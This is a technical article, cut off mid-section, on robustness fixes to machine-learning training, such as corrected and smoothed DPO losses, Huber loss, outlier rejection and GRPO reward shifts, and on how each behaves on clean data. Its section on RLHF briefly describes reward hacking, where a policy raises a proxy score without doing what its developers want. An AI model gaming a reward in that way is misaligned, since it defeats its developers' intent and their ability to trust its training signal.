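# Robustness fixes that leave training unchanged when the threat they guard against is absent

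## What it means for a fix to leave training unchanged

A robustness fix is a change to a machine-learning system's training that guards against a particular failure, such as wrong labels, a loophole in the reward, or tampering with the inputs. The change usually reduces ordinary performance, with no benefit if the failure never occurs. Designers have therefore looked for fixes that reduce to ordinary training when there is nothing to guard against.

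Suppose a team trains a chatbot on pairs of answers in which human annotators have marked the better one. The team suspects that one label in ten marks the worse answer instead. This is a reasonable worry, since *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. *RE-PO* (2025), a paper on noisy preference data, cites a finding that ten extra percentage points of label noise can cut a model's win rate (the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its answers) by tens of points. So the team trains with a loss function that corrects for a 10% error rate. An audit later shows that the labels were correct.

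The *baseline objective* is the training objective the team would have used if it had suspected nothing. The *threat* is the failure it feared, here swapped labels, and the *threat level* is the size it assumed, here 10%. The *fix* is the change it made in response, here the label correction. Other fixes alter the reward, the data, the actions or the prompts. Many fixes have a *neutral setting*, a parameter value at which the fix becomes identical to the baseline objective. For the label correction, that value is an error rate of zero. The team used an error rate of 0.1 on *clean* data, meaning data free of the threat. Any harm from this mismatch is called *over-correction*.

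### The objectives that fixes modify

In supervised training, every example comes with a right answer, and the loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from that answer. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word), summed over the text. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

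When the goal is an answer that people like, there is no single right text to copy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets round this in three steps, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets them out. Developers train a model that can follow instructions. They collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, a network that gives each answer a score. Then they train the language model, which the field calls the policy, to write answers with high scores. The score is only a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want, and a policy can learn to raise it without doing what they want. That is reward hacking. The usual guard is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

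$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the starting model's, averaged over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models' probabilities agree everywhere. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly drift from the starting model is penalized, and $\beta = 0$ is the neutral setting. Lambert notes that KL penalties have become less common as training has moved towards tasks with checkable answers, and that many codebases for reasoning models turn them off entirely.

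Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. For each pair of answers, it computes the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the starting model's, once for the preferred answer and once for the rejected one, and $h$ is the first log-ratio minus the second. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\sigma(\beta h)$ is the policy's implied probability that a person would choose the preferred answer. The KL penalty is built into this loss. A baseline objective can thus contain guards of its own, so "unchanged" means unchanged relative to the training the team would otherwise have run.

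Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, devised the correction in the opening example. For a flip rate $\varepsilon$ the corrected loss is

$$\widehat{\mathcal L}_{\varepsilon} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal L(\text{label as given}) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal L(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the DPO loss. Averaged over random flips at rate $\varepsilon$, this equals the DPO loss on the true labels, and at $\varepsilon = 0$ it is the DPO loss exactly.

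At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the corrected loss changes training even when the labels are clean. It equals the DPO loss minus $\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\beta h$. In DPO, each pair has a weight between 0 and 1 in the gradient, and this weight falls towards 0 as the policy learns the pair. The correction adds a constant 0.125 to that weight. A pair that the policy already orders correctly with 99% confidence therefore has a weight of 0.135 instead of the 0.01 it has in DPO.

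The result is overconfidence. Suppose 80% of people really do prefer one answer to another. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the policy would settle at 80% under DPO and at 87.5% under the corrected loss. The other 20% of the labels are honest disagreement, but the correction treats more than a third of them as mistakes. Where 90% or more of people agree, it pushes the policy towards certainty. How much worse this makes the chatbot's answers has to be measured.

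### Four strengths of the property

In the strictest sense, a fix leaves training unchanged if every gradient step is identical with and without it. One example comes from reinforcement learning, where policy-gradient methods raise the probability of actions that earned more reward than expected and lower the probability of the others. An action's *advantage* is how much better its result is than the policy's average in the same situation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, estimates that average by sampling several answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

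*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, uses the example of four attempts at a maths question with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If a developer penalises wrong answers by scoring them −1 instead of 0, the mean becomes 0 and the standard deviation becomes 1, but the advantages stay the same. *Shop-R1* (2025), which trains models to imitate online shoppers, proves more generally that adding a constant to all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves GRPO's gradients unchanged.

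This change produces the same gradients as the baseline whether or not the model's wrong answers are a problem, so it doesn't harm training but gives no protection either. A useful fix has to match the baseline objective when the threat is absent and depart from it when the threat is present.

An almost identical reward does not guarantee an almost identical training step. *ViRA* (2026) considers a group of correct answers, one of which receives a small penalty. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the penalised answer in a group of $N$ gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{N-1}$, however small the penalty. For twelve answers that is −3.32, far below the −1 that a wrong answer gets in a group where half the answers are right. With no penalty, all twelve rewards would be equal and the group would not change the model. A fix can therefore leave training unchanged at its neutral setting, yet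 change it abruptly when its parameter moves even slightly away from that setting.

A weaker version of the property requires only that the optimum stay the same. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studies shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide an agent's learning. If the extra reward for moving between two states is the difference between the values of some fixed function at those states, the best policy stays the best. (Discounting aside, these rewards cancel around any loop, so the agent gains no extra reward by returning to a state.) The paper also proves the converse: apart from rescaling, any other change to the reward may lead to a worse policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

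Shaping rewards of this kind do change the path to the optimum, however. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with these rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them that started from different estimates of how good each action is. The rewards don't change the result if training runs to convergence, but they may if it stops early, as expensive training often does.

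Other fixes shift the optimum but come with a bound on the loss of performance. A standard example is Huber's estimator, which limits the pull of extreme data points in a regression. *Robust heavy-tailed versions of generalized linear models with applications in actuarial science* (Gagnon and Wang, 2023) mentions that the estimator has 95% efficiency when its tuning constant is set to the customary 1.345. It therefore needs about 5% more observations to match the precision of ordinary least squares on clean data with normally distributed errors. The user knows this worst case before starting, provided those assumptions about the clean data hold.

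The loss of performance may also vanish as the amount of data grows. Worst-case training minimises the highest average loss over all distributions within a distance $r$ of the training sample, instead of the average loss on the sample. For small $r$, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) approximates this worst case as the ordinary average plus $\sqrt{r}$ times the standard deviation of the loss. If the developer sets $r = 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, the extra term equals the standard error of the average. It is a tenth of a standard deviation at 100 examples and a hundredth at 10,000. If $r$ is fixed, the extra term does not vanish as the developer collects more data.

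In all four cases, a fix can still add computation and delay. It may reproduce every gradient step but make each one slower. A team that tries five flip rates before settling on zero ends up with the model that plain DPO would have produced, but after five training runs instead of one.

### Anscombe's insurance policies

The best vocabulary for these drawbacks is older than machine learning. Scientists began arguing in the nineteenth century about whether to discard a reading that lies far from the others. The astronomer Bessel stated in 1838 that he had never rejected an observation merely because its residual (its distance from the fitted value) was large. Peirce proposed a criterion based on probability in 1852, and many others followed. Nearly all of them treated rejection as a kind of significance test and argued about how often a rule should reject readings.

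Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, thought they had mistaken the problem. A chemist who applies a rejection rule to routine analyses may already be sure that bad readings occur, and wants protection against them rather than a test of whether they exist. Anscombe compared such a rule to a householder's fire insurance. Anyone choosing a policy has to consider the premium, how much protection the policy gives if there is a fire, and how much danger of fire there really is.

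Anscombe gave the first two an exact meaning. The *premium* is the percentage increase in the variance of the estimate that results from using the rule when every observation is good. The *protection* is the reduction in variance, or in mean squared error, when some observations are spurious. Guttman and Smith (1969), in *Investigation of Rules for Dealing With Outliers in Small Samples*, wrote both as formulas. If $\bar y$ is the ordinary mean, $\hat\mu$ the estimate under the rule and $\mu$ the true value, then

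$$\text{premium}=\frac{V(\hat\mu)-V(\bar y)}{V(\bar y)},\qquad \text{protection}=\frac{E(\bar y-\mu)^2-E(\hat\mu-\mu)^2}{E(\bar y-\mu)^2}$$

with the premium computed on clean data and the protection on data that contain a bad reading. On clean data the second formula gives minus the premium, since a policy with no fire to cover is simply money spent.

Variance was a convenience. Anscombe accepted that any other measure of expected loss would serve, and for a trained model the natural currency is accuracy, reward or win rate. The calculations also left out computing cost, with the remark that where one cannot ignore it, it belongs in the premium. (Writers on AI safety have a looser expression, "alignment tax", for performance given up for the sake of safety.)

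Anscombe's simplest rule discards the reading with the largest residual if that residual exceeds $C$ standard deviations. In a large sample, a premium of 2% corresponds to $C = 3.14$ and a premium of 1% to $C = 3.37$, the cut-off Wright had recommended in 1884 because he thought it would do little damage. Anscombe expected few people to object to a 2% premium, since rounding observations to the nearest half standard deviation increases the variance by about as much, and analysts did that just to simplify their sums. Doubling the premium from 1% to 2% adds little protection, because the error in a bad reading must reach about 5.4 standard deviations before the 1% rule works well and about 5.1 before the 2% rule does.

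A low premium does not by itself make a rule worth using, though. Anscombe found that with only three readings and an unknown standard deviation, a rule with a 2% premium has only an even chance of catching a reading that is off by 79 standard deviations. He called this "utterly useless and absurd".

The third question, about the danger, gets only brief treatment. Estimating how often spurious readings occur takes a great many readings, and a householder who knows that fires happen does not worry much about the odds if the insurance premium is moderate and the cover is good. This reasoning is sensible when the premium is 2%. It is much less sensible when a fix takes away a large share of a model's performance, because the choice then depends on whether the threat is more likely than the break-even probability, at which the expected premium equals the expected protection.

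### Having a neutral setting and reaching it unaided

The fix had a neutral setting, an error rate of zero, but the team with the clean labels put a different rate into the corrected loss and so changed its training needlessly. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the learner knows the error rate, and in practice they tune it by cross-validation, checking candidate values on held-out data. This may bring a team's setting back towards zero. But the held-out labels normally come from the same annotators as the rest, so they are an imperfect check on whether those annotators made mistakes.

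Anscombe's rejection rule, by contrast, does not have to be switched off when the readings are good. If no residual exceeds the cut-off, the estimate is exactly the plain average, so the rule matches the baseline on most small clean samples. Its premium comes entirely from false alarms. At the 2% premium, it rejects roughly one good reading in 600.

*A Simple Robust Procedure in Instrumental Variables Regression* (2026) gives a modern version of the same account for a method that economists use to estimate causal effects. Its trimming procedures lose efficiency on clean data because they sometimes remove sound observations, and the loss shrinks as the cut-off rises. An infinite cut-off would eliminate the loss, but it would also remove the protection. In practice, users pick a finite cut-off and rely on clean data not to trigger the trimming.

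Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method on which GRPO builds, has a similar guard against destructively large updates. PPO tracks the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and under the old one, and stops rewarding further movement once the ratio leaves a band around 1. Lambert explains that inside the band, PPO takes the ordinary policy-gradient step. This clipping therefore has no effect if the updates stay small, and no one has to decide in advance whether it is needed. It can also block useful updates. A key reasoning step that starts with a low probability may need a large change, but it gets no gradient once its ratio leaves the band, which can prevent the model from learning to produce it reliably.

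A fix that reduces to the ordinary objective when a parameter is set to zero helps only a developer who knows that the threat is absent, and that developer would have little reason to use the fix. It is more useful for a fix to return to ordinary training on its own when the data are clean, because the developer then doesn't need to know whether the threat is present. This works only if the threat leaves a visible trace in the data, and how much the fix changes training on clean data depends on how often those data happen to show something similar. Outliers and oversized updates leave such traces, but a single swapped preference label may look just like honest disagreement.

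*Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024), citing *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (2022), reports that researchers can often modify a robust algorithm that relies on a known level of corruption so that it succeeds without that knowledge. Success here means meeting an error guarantee tied to the true, unknown level of corruption. This doesn't require the algorithm to reproduce the ordinary estimate when the true level is zero, so it can meet the guarantee and still be less accurate than the ordinary estimate on clean data.

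## Losses that limit the influence of outlying examples

Anscombe's rule either keeps a reading or discards it. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed keeping every reading but limiting how much any one of them can affect the estimate. Many later losses for data with wrong labels use the same idea, including several for training language models.

### Huber's loss

Least squares assigns a residual $r$ the loss $r^2/2$. A reading's pull on the estimate is the derivative of its loss, here $r$ itself, so a reading 100 standard deviations away pulls 100 times as hard as a reading one standard deviation away. Huber's loss, with residuals in units of the standard deviation, is

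$$\rho_k(r)=\begin{cases} r^2/2 & \text{if } |r|\le k\\ k|r|-k^2/2 & \text{if } |r|>k\end{cases}$$

The Huber loss equals squared error for residuals of magnitude up to a cut-off $k$. Beyond $k$ it grows linearly, so the magnitude of its gradient with respect to the residual stays at $k$ however large the residual is. Setting $k=\infty$ gives squared error for every example and leaves training unchanged.

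Huber also worked out which $k$ to use. Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the readings may come from any symmetric distribution at all, and that the rest are Gaussian (normally distributed). The cut-off that keeps the worst possible variance as low as it can be satisfies

$$\frac{2\varphi(k)}{k}-2\Phi(-k)=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard Gaussian. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, $k$ goes to infinity and the loss becomes squared error. The premium on clean Gaussian data also goes to zero. In large samples its values are:

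| Assumed contamination | Cut-off $k$ | Good readings beyond the cut-off | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.14 | 25% | 8% |
| 5.8% | 1.345 | 18% | 5% |
| 0.8% | 2 | 4.6% | 1% |
| 0.03% | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

Huber's estimate has a higher variance than the plain average on clean Gaussian data because the loss limits the influence of any large residual, whatever its cause. At the customary $k=1.345$, nearly one good reading in five lies beyond the cut-off by chance. The average is the most precise unbiased estimate for such data, and it gets that precision by using the full distance of every reading. The increase in variance is still only 5%, since a reading beyond the cut-off still pulls the estimate in the right direction. But Huber's estimate almost never equals the average. In a clean sample of 20, the chance that no residual exceeds 1.345 is about 2%, whereas Anscombe's rule leaves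 most such samples unchanged.

These premiums assume that clean data are Gaussian, which is doubtful. In the survey *Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1973) concluded from reports on industrial, medical and seismological data that 5–10% wrong values were typical. Even careful measurements without gross errors tend to have longer tails than the Gaussian, and Hampel calculated that the average is only 80–93% efficient for error distributions typical of such measurements. On data like these, a loss that limits the influence of large residuals can beat least squares even when there are no gross errors, which makes the premium negative.

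### Cut-offs chosen from the data

A fixed cut-off loses efficiency on clean data however large the sample, because the same share of good readings always lies beyond it. Raising the cut-off far enough to spare them all would let moderate outliers through. In *A Class of Robust and Fully Efficient Regression Estimators*, Gervini and Yohai (2002) avoided this problem for regression by making the cut-off depend on whether the sample has more large residuals than clean data would produce.

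One adaptive procedure for linear regression starts with a highly robust but imprecise fit and computes each observation's residual from it. For every threshold of 2.5 standard deviations or more, it compares the share of residuals beyond the threshold with the share expected under a Gaussian distribution. The largest excess is the estimated proportion of outliers. The procedure drops that proportion of the observations, starting with the largest residuals, and runs ordinary least squares on the rest. In a sample of 1,000 observations with Gaussian residuals, about 12 would lie beyond 2.5 standard deviations. If the sample has 12, a fixed cut-off at 2.5 drops all of them, while the adaptive procedure drops few or none. If the sample has 42, the adaptive procedure drops about 30.

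With Gaussian errors, as the sample grows, the excess shrinks to zero, the cut-off goes to infinity, and the estimate becomes as precise as least squares. The procedure still keeps the starting fit's resistance to samples in which almost half the observations are bad. The worst-case bias barely rises, for example from 0.83 to 0.85 at 10% contamination when the starting point is one of the usual robust fits.

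Full efficiency holds only in the limit, however. Gervini and Yohai simulated clean Gaussian regressions and reported the efficiency of each method relative to least squares. Converted into premiums, their results for the better of two starting fits are:

| Observations | Fixed cut-off, 5 coefficients | Adaptive cut-off, 5 coefficients | Adaptive cut-off, 2 coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 335% | 335% | 54% |
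| 50 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| 100 | 41% | 35% | 12% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% | 12% |
| 500 | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 4% | 4% |

In small samples the starting fit is so imprecise that its residuals are a poor guide to which observations are bad, and chance alone often produces more large residuals than expected. Even with 1,000 observations, the method loses about as much efficiency on clean data as Huber's loss does at its customary setting. It gives much more protection, though, because Huber's loss does not guard a regression against observations with extreme values of the explanatory variables.

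The simulations also support Hampel's point about long tails. In a regression with two coefficients, 1,000 observations and errors from a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, least squares had an efficiency of 47% and the adaptive procedure 90%, although the data contained no planted outliers. The adaptive procedure still loses some efficiency on clean samples of ordinary size. The later discussion of unknown threat levels explains why some loss must remain somewhere.

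### Generalised cross-entropy

In classification the outlying examples are those whose labels the model finds improbable. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the labelled class, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p$. It has no upper limit, and training therefore works hardest on the labels that the model contradicts most. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed instead

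$$\mathcal L_q=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1$$

The loss tends to $-\log p$ as $q$ goes to 0, because $p^q=e^{q\log p}$ is approximately $1+q\log p$ for small $q$. At $q=1$ the loss is $1-p$, which is half the mean absolute error. For $q$ between 0 and 1, the loss is at most $1/q$.

The gradient is that of cross-entropy multiplied by $p^q$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the example's label. At $q=0.7$, the value in most of Zhang and Sabuncu's experiments, an example keeps 93% of its gradient when $p$ is 90%, 62% when $p$ is 50%, and 4% when $p$ is 1%. Many wrong labels have a probability near 1%, but so does the correct label on a photograph of an unusual-looking cat. The loss therefore also shrinks the gradients the model needs to learn to recognise that cat. Early in training, the problem affects every example. With 100 classes, an untrained model gives every label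 a probability of about 1%, and the examples it happens to learn first then gain weight relative to the others.

Experiments on image recognition show the effect clearly at $q=1$. On clean CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, training with mean absolute error reached at most 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven. On clean CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, raising $q$ slowed training and lowered the final accuracy. Zhang and Sabuncu plot that comparison, but their accuracy tables start at 10% noise, so they give no figure for the accuracy lost on clean data at the recommended $q=0.7$.

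The protection can be large, but it depends on the kind of error. With 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels replaced at random, accuracy was 48.2% with cross-entropy and 61.8% with $q=0.7$. When 40% of the labels in certain CIFAR-10 classes were changed to a similar class, such as cat to dog, accuracy was 80.1% with cross-entropy and only 76.7% with $q=0.7$. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that the network becomes confident in such labels, and the loss then gives them nearly full weight.

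They also tried a truncated version that gives no gradient to examples with $p$ below 0.5. Because almost every example starts below that threshold, they trained on the whole CIFAR-10 training set for the first 40 of 120 passes before starting the truncation. They suggest choosing $q$ by accuracy on held-out data, but in their experiments the held-out labels were as noisy as the training labels.

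### Capping and down-weighting preference pairs

DPO's loss already resembles Huber's. When the policy strongly contradicts a label, the loss grows in proportion to the margin $h$, and the pair's weight in the gradient approaches 1 without exceeding it. Several newer methods instead reduce the weight of such pairs.

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) limits the influence of outlying examples by adding the term $1-p$, multiplied by $\alpha$, to the DPO loss. Here $p=\sigma(\beta h)$ is the policy's implied probability for the labelled preference, and $1-p$ is generalised cross-entropy at $q=1$. At the paper's setting of $\alpha=14$, a pair has the most weight in the gradient when $p$ is about 46%. A pair whose label the policy contradicts with certainty has a quarter of that weight.

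Liang and colleagues prove that random flips do not move the optimum of the added term as long as they affect fewer than half the labels. This is because the optimum depends only on which answer the majority prefers, and the policy should then choose that answer with certainty. On clean labels, this exaggerates the majority's preference. Where 80% of people honestly prefer one answer, the combined loss at $\alpha=14$ settles at about 98%, and an honest 60% becomes 88%. They restrict $\alpha$ to 1 or more, so their method has no setting that leaves training unchanged. They accept that DPO's own weighting may suit clean preference data, but add that such data are rare.

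The full method has two more parts. Partway through training, it discards the 20% of pairs with the largest losses. It then generates new answers to the affected prompts, labels them as worse than the original answers, and adds the new pairs with the smallest losses to the data. The table gives the share of comparisons that each version won on a dialogue benchmark, with GPT-4 as the judge, after the experimenters had flipped none, 20% or 40% of the training labels:

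| Training method | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.60 | 86.21 | 82.67 |
| Robust loss alone | 89.19 | 87.58 | 86.34 |
| Robust loss and filtering | 89.44 | 88.20 | 88.07 |
| Full ROPO | 91.06 | 88.63 | 87.70 |

The robust loss alone scores 1.4 points lower than DPO with no added flips and 1.4 points higher with 20% added flips. If the difference changes linearly, the two would perform equally at around 10%. This is a rough estimate because the DPO figure with no added flips comes from a published model, not from a run alongside the others. The full method outperformed DPO by 0.5 to 22 points with no added flips in all six combinations of model and data set, but it also trains on newly generated pairs, so the gap does not measure the effect of the loss alone.

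The filter discards 20% of the pairs whether or not any labels are wrong. In a test on summarisation data with artificial flips, 60% of the pairs it would discard had flipped labels and the other 40% had their original labels. For a filter based on the DPO loss, only 34% had flipped labels. The 2025 conference version of *ROPO* reports that the method's advantage over its rivals increases with the noise rate, as one would expect of a fix that discards data even when no labels are wrong.

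Dr. DPO, the method of *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), reduces weights more smoothly. Each pair's weight is proportional to $e^{-\ell/\beta'}$, where $\ell$ is its DPO loss, and the weights become equal as $\beta'$ goes to infinity. Even with no added label flips, the model trained with Dr. DPO did better than the one trained with DPO, picking the preferred answer in 66.2% of pairs against 63.6%. At 40% flips, the figures were 58.8% and 55.2%. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes, however, that a high loss can also come from a clean but difficult comparison.

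Statisticians winsorize data by replacing extreme values with less extreme ones instead of deleting them. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a soft version of this to the pairs with the highest losses, so that hard examples keep some influence. After a warm-up period, it also blends in the reversed label for a limited number of pairs that conflict with the direction training has taken. The paper reports consistent improvements over DPO on safety data with four base models, especially under artificial label flips, but its summary of the results gives no separate figure for unflipped labels.

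### Estimating how reliable the labels are

None of these preference losses adjusts its strength to the overall error rate. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization*, the first version of the paper now called *RE-PO*, estimate that rate during training. Each annotator has a reliability $\eta$, the probability that a label from this annotator matches the underlying preference. The estimated probability that a particular label is correct is then

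$$w=\frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

The policy trains towards $w$ instead of 1, with the loss $-w\log p-(1-w)\log(1-p)$. The method then moves $\eta$ towards the average $w$ of that annotator's labels and repeats the cycle. At $\eta=1$ every $w$ is 1 and the loss is DPO's, so the method has a neutral setting that its own updates to $\eta$ could reach.

A pair's weight in the gradient is $w-p$. At $\eta=0.9$, a pair with $p=0.5$ has a weight of 0.4, compared with 0.5 under DPO, and a pair with $p=0.01$ has a weight of 0.07, compared with 0.99. Because $w$ is larger than $p$ whenever $\eta$ is above one half, a suspicious label loses most of its influence on the gradient but does not change the gradient's direction, although Cao and colleagues describe training on a noisy label as turning towards the opposite preference.

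Cao and colleagues prove that $\eta$ converges to an annotator's true reliability if the policy is perfectly calibrated, meaning its probabilities already match the true preferences. In practice, the policy must learn those probabilities from the same labels. Perfectly reliable annotators who split 80 to 20 produce the same labels as annotators who split 87.5 to 12.5 and make mistakes 10% of the time. Only pairs on which the labels agree more than 90% of the time can rule out the second explanation. If the data have few such pairs, $\eta$ may settle below 1 even though the annotators make no mistakes, and the method then sharpens the policy's preferences as the correction in the opening example does.

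The reported gains are up to 7.0% in win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and 5.4% on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of chatbot answers. The paper's first version described the method as "consistently enhancing" four training algorithms. The conference version, *RE-PO*, changed this to "generally enhancing", which suggests that some combinations did not benefit.

### Zero added noise is not zero noise

In papers on preference training, 0% noise usually means that the experimenters flipped no labels, so the annotators' own mistakes are still in the data. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) applied another robust version of DPO to HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons, and found substantial noise. Removing the suspected mislabels improved the results of several training methods. Liang and colleagues also saw gains with no added flips,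 and took them as evidence that the data already contained many errors.

When no noise is added, a method's gain is the benefit of protecting against existing label errors minus any harm the method does to training, and both could be large. An improvement after removing suspicious pairs does not prove that their labels were wrong. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found that difficult pairs can destabilise training with preference losses even though they hold useful information, so removing them might help DPO even when every label is right. Dr. DPO's 2.6-point advantage on unflipped data could come from reducing the influence of wrong labels or of difficult pairs, and it does not show how much the method would harm training on labels known to be correct.

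## Corrections based on an estimated error rate

The preference losses described so far reduce the weight of individual labels that look wrong. A developer can instead estimate what share of the labels are wrong, without knowing which, and subtract the average effect of the mistakes. The label correction in the opening example does this. How much it changes training on clean data depends on the estimate.

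### Deriving the correction for flipped labels

Let $\mathcal L_{+}$ be the DPO loss on a pair with its true label and $\mathcal L_{-}$ the loss with that label reversed. The developer sees only the label as given, which is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. Suppose the new loss is $a$ times the loss on the label as given plus $b$ times the loss with it reversed. Its average over random flips is

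$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)a+\varepsilon b\big]\,\mathcal L_{+}+\big[\varepsilon a+(1-\varepsilon)b\big]\,\mathcal L_{-}$$

This equals the true loss $\mathcal L_{+}$ if the coefficient of $\mathcal L_{+}$ is 1 and the coefficient of $\mathcal L_{-}$ is 0. Solving the two equations gives

$$a=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon},\qquad b=-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

which is the corrected loss from the opening example. Natarajan and colleagues introduced the method for classification in 2013, and Chowdhury and colleagues call their version for preferences robust DPO, or rDPO. At $\varepsilon=0$ the coefficients are 1 and 0, and rDPO is DPO.

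The coefficients grow as $\varepsilon$ approaches one half. At a 10% flip rate they are 1.125 and −0.125, and at 40% they are 3 and −2, so the corrected loss becomes a difference between two large quantities and varies more from sample to sample. Chowdhury and colleagues show that rDPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many noisy pairs as DPO needs clean pairs, which is 1.6 times as many at 10% and 25 times at 40%.

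An older remedy, label smoothing, has the opposite sign. In 2023 Eric Mitchell proposed a smoothed version of DPO, called conservative DPO or cDPO, with the loss

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal L(\text{label as given})+\varepsilon\,\mathcal L(\text{label reversed})$$

Like rDPO, cDPO becomes DPO at $\varepsilon=0$. When $\varepsilon>0$, rDPO adds a constant to each pair's weight in the gradient, while cDPO subtracts $\varepsilon$ from it.

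### What the two losses do to honest disagreement

Suppose a share $s$ of the labels favour answer A over answer B. With enough data and a flexible enough model, DPO settles where the policy's implied probability for A is $s$. The other two losses settle at

$$\text{rDPO: }\ \frac{s-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\qquad\qquad \text{cDPO: }\ s+\varepsilon-2\varepsilon s$$

The cDPO formula is also the share of labels that would favour A after random flips at rate $\varepsilon$, and the rDPO formula is its inverse. Smoothing therefore imitates the noise, while rDPO undoes it. With both methods set for 10% errors, the results are:

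| Loss | 80% prefer A, labels clean | 80% prefer A, 10% of labels flipped | 95% prefer A, labels clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 80% | 74% | 95% |
| rDPO | 87.5% | 80% | no optimum |
| cDPO | 74% | 69.2% | 86% |

When the labels do contain errors, rDPO recovers the true 80%. cDPO ends up further from it than DPO does, because its smoothing adds simulated errors to the real ones. On clean labels, rDPO exaggerates the majority's preference and cDPO understates it. Neither changes which answer the policy favours, so a test that checks only the ordering of answers will not detect the harm.

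In the last column the rDPO formula gives 106.25%, which no probability can reach. If $\pi_A$ is the policy's implied probability for A, the average loss is

$$-1.0625\log \pi_A+0.0625\log(1-\pi_A)$$

As $\pi_A$ approaches 1, the last term goes to minus infinity. Training can therefore lower the loss without limit by making the policy more confident, whereas DPO's loss cannot fall below zero.

Most preference data sets contain each pair only once, so the observed agreement on each pair is 100%. The rDPO formula then gives 112.5% for every pair, even when 10% of the labels are wrong. The policy stays finite only because different pairs share the model's parameters and pull them in different directions, or because training stops. Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantees assume bounded parameters, which rules out divergence in the theory, but a developer has to get the same effect from early stopping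 or some other limit. Under cDPO, by contrast, a pair that appears once has its optimum at 90%, and the gradient lowers the policy's confidence if it rises above that.

Another way to use the same error rate avoids the runaway loss. The developer can model the noisy label directly and minimise

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\beta h)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-\beta h)\big]$$

Chowdhury and colleagues set this loss aside because its average under noise does not equal the DPO loss. But whenever rDPO has a minimum, this loss has its minimum in the same place. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, it never falls below 0.105. It still over-corrects on clean data, but where nearly everyone agrees, its gradient shrinks as the policy becomes confident.

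In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments, rDPO did better than smoothing, as the algebra suggests. They trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and flipped 40% of the preference labels. After 1,000 steps the mean reward was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with cDPO and 0.99 with rDPO. DPO on unflipped labels also reached 0.99. But this test favours rDPO. The classifier had decided every label before the flips, so rDPO had no honest disagreement to exaggerate, and pushing the policy towards certainty could only help.

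On Anthropic's human comparisons, where the error rate is unknown, a flip rate of 10% gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs among the four rates tried (10%, 20%, 30% and 40%). With Llama-2-7b as the policy, rDPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, DPO by 45.8% and cDPO by 39.2%. Since 10% was the lowest rate tried, a lower one might have done better. Held-out accuracy also measures only the ordering of each pair. The reported comparisons do not include rDPO trained on labels known to be clean, so they do not directly measure how much performance the correction loses when the labels have no errors.

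### Error rates of automatic checkers

The same algebra applies when a program supplies the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker compares a model's final answer with a reference answer, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. The false-positive rate $\rho^{+}$ is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and the false-negative rate $\rho^{-}$ is the share of right answers that it rejects.

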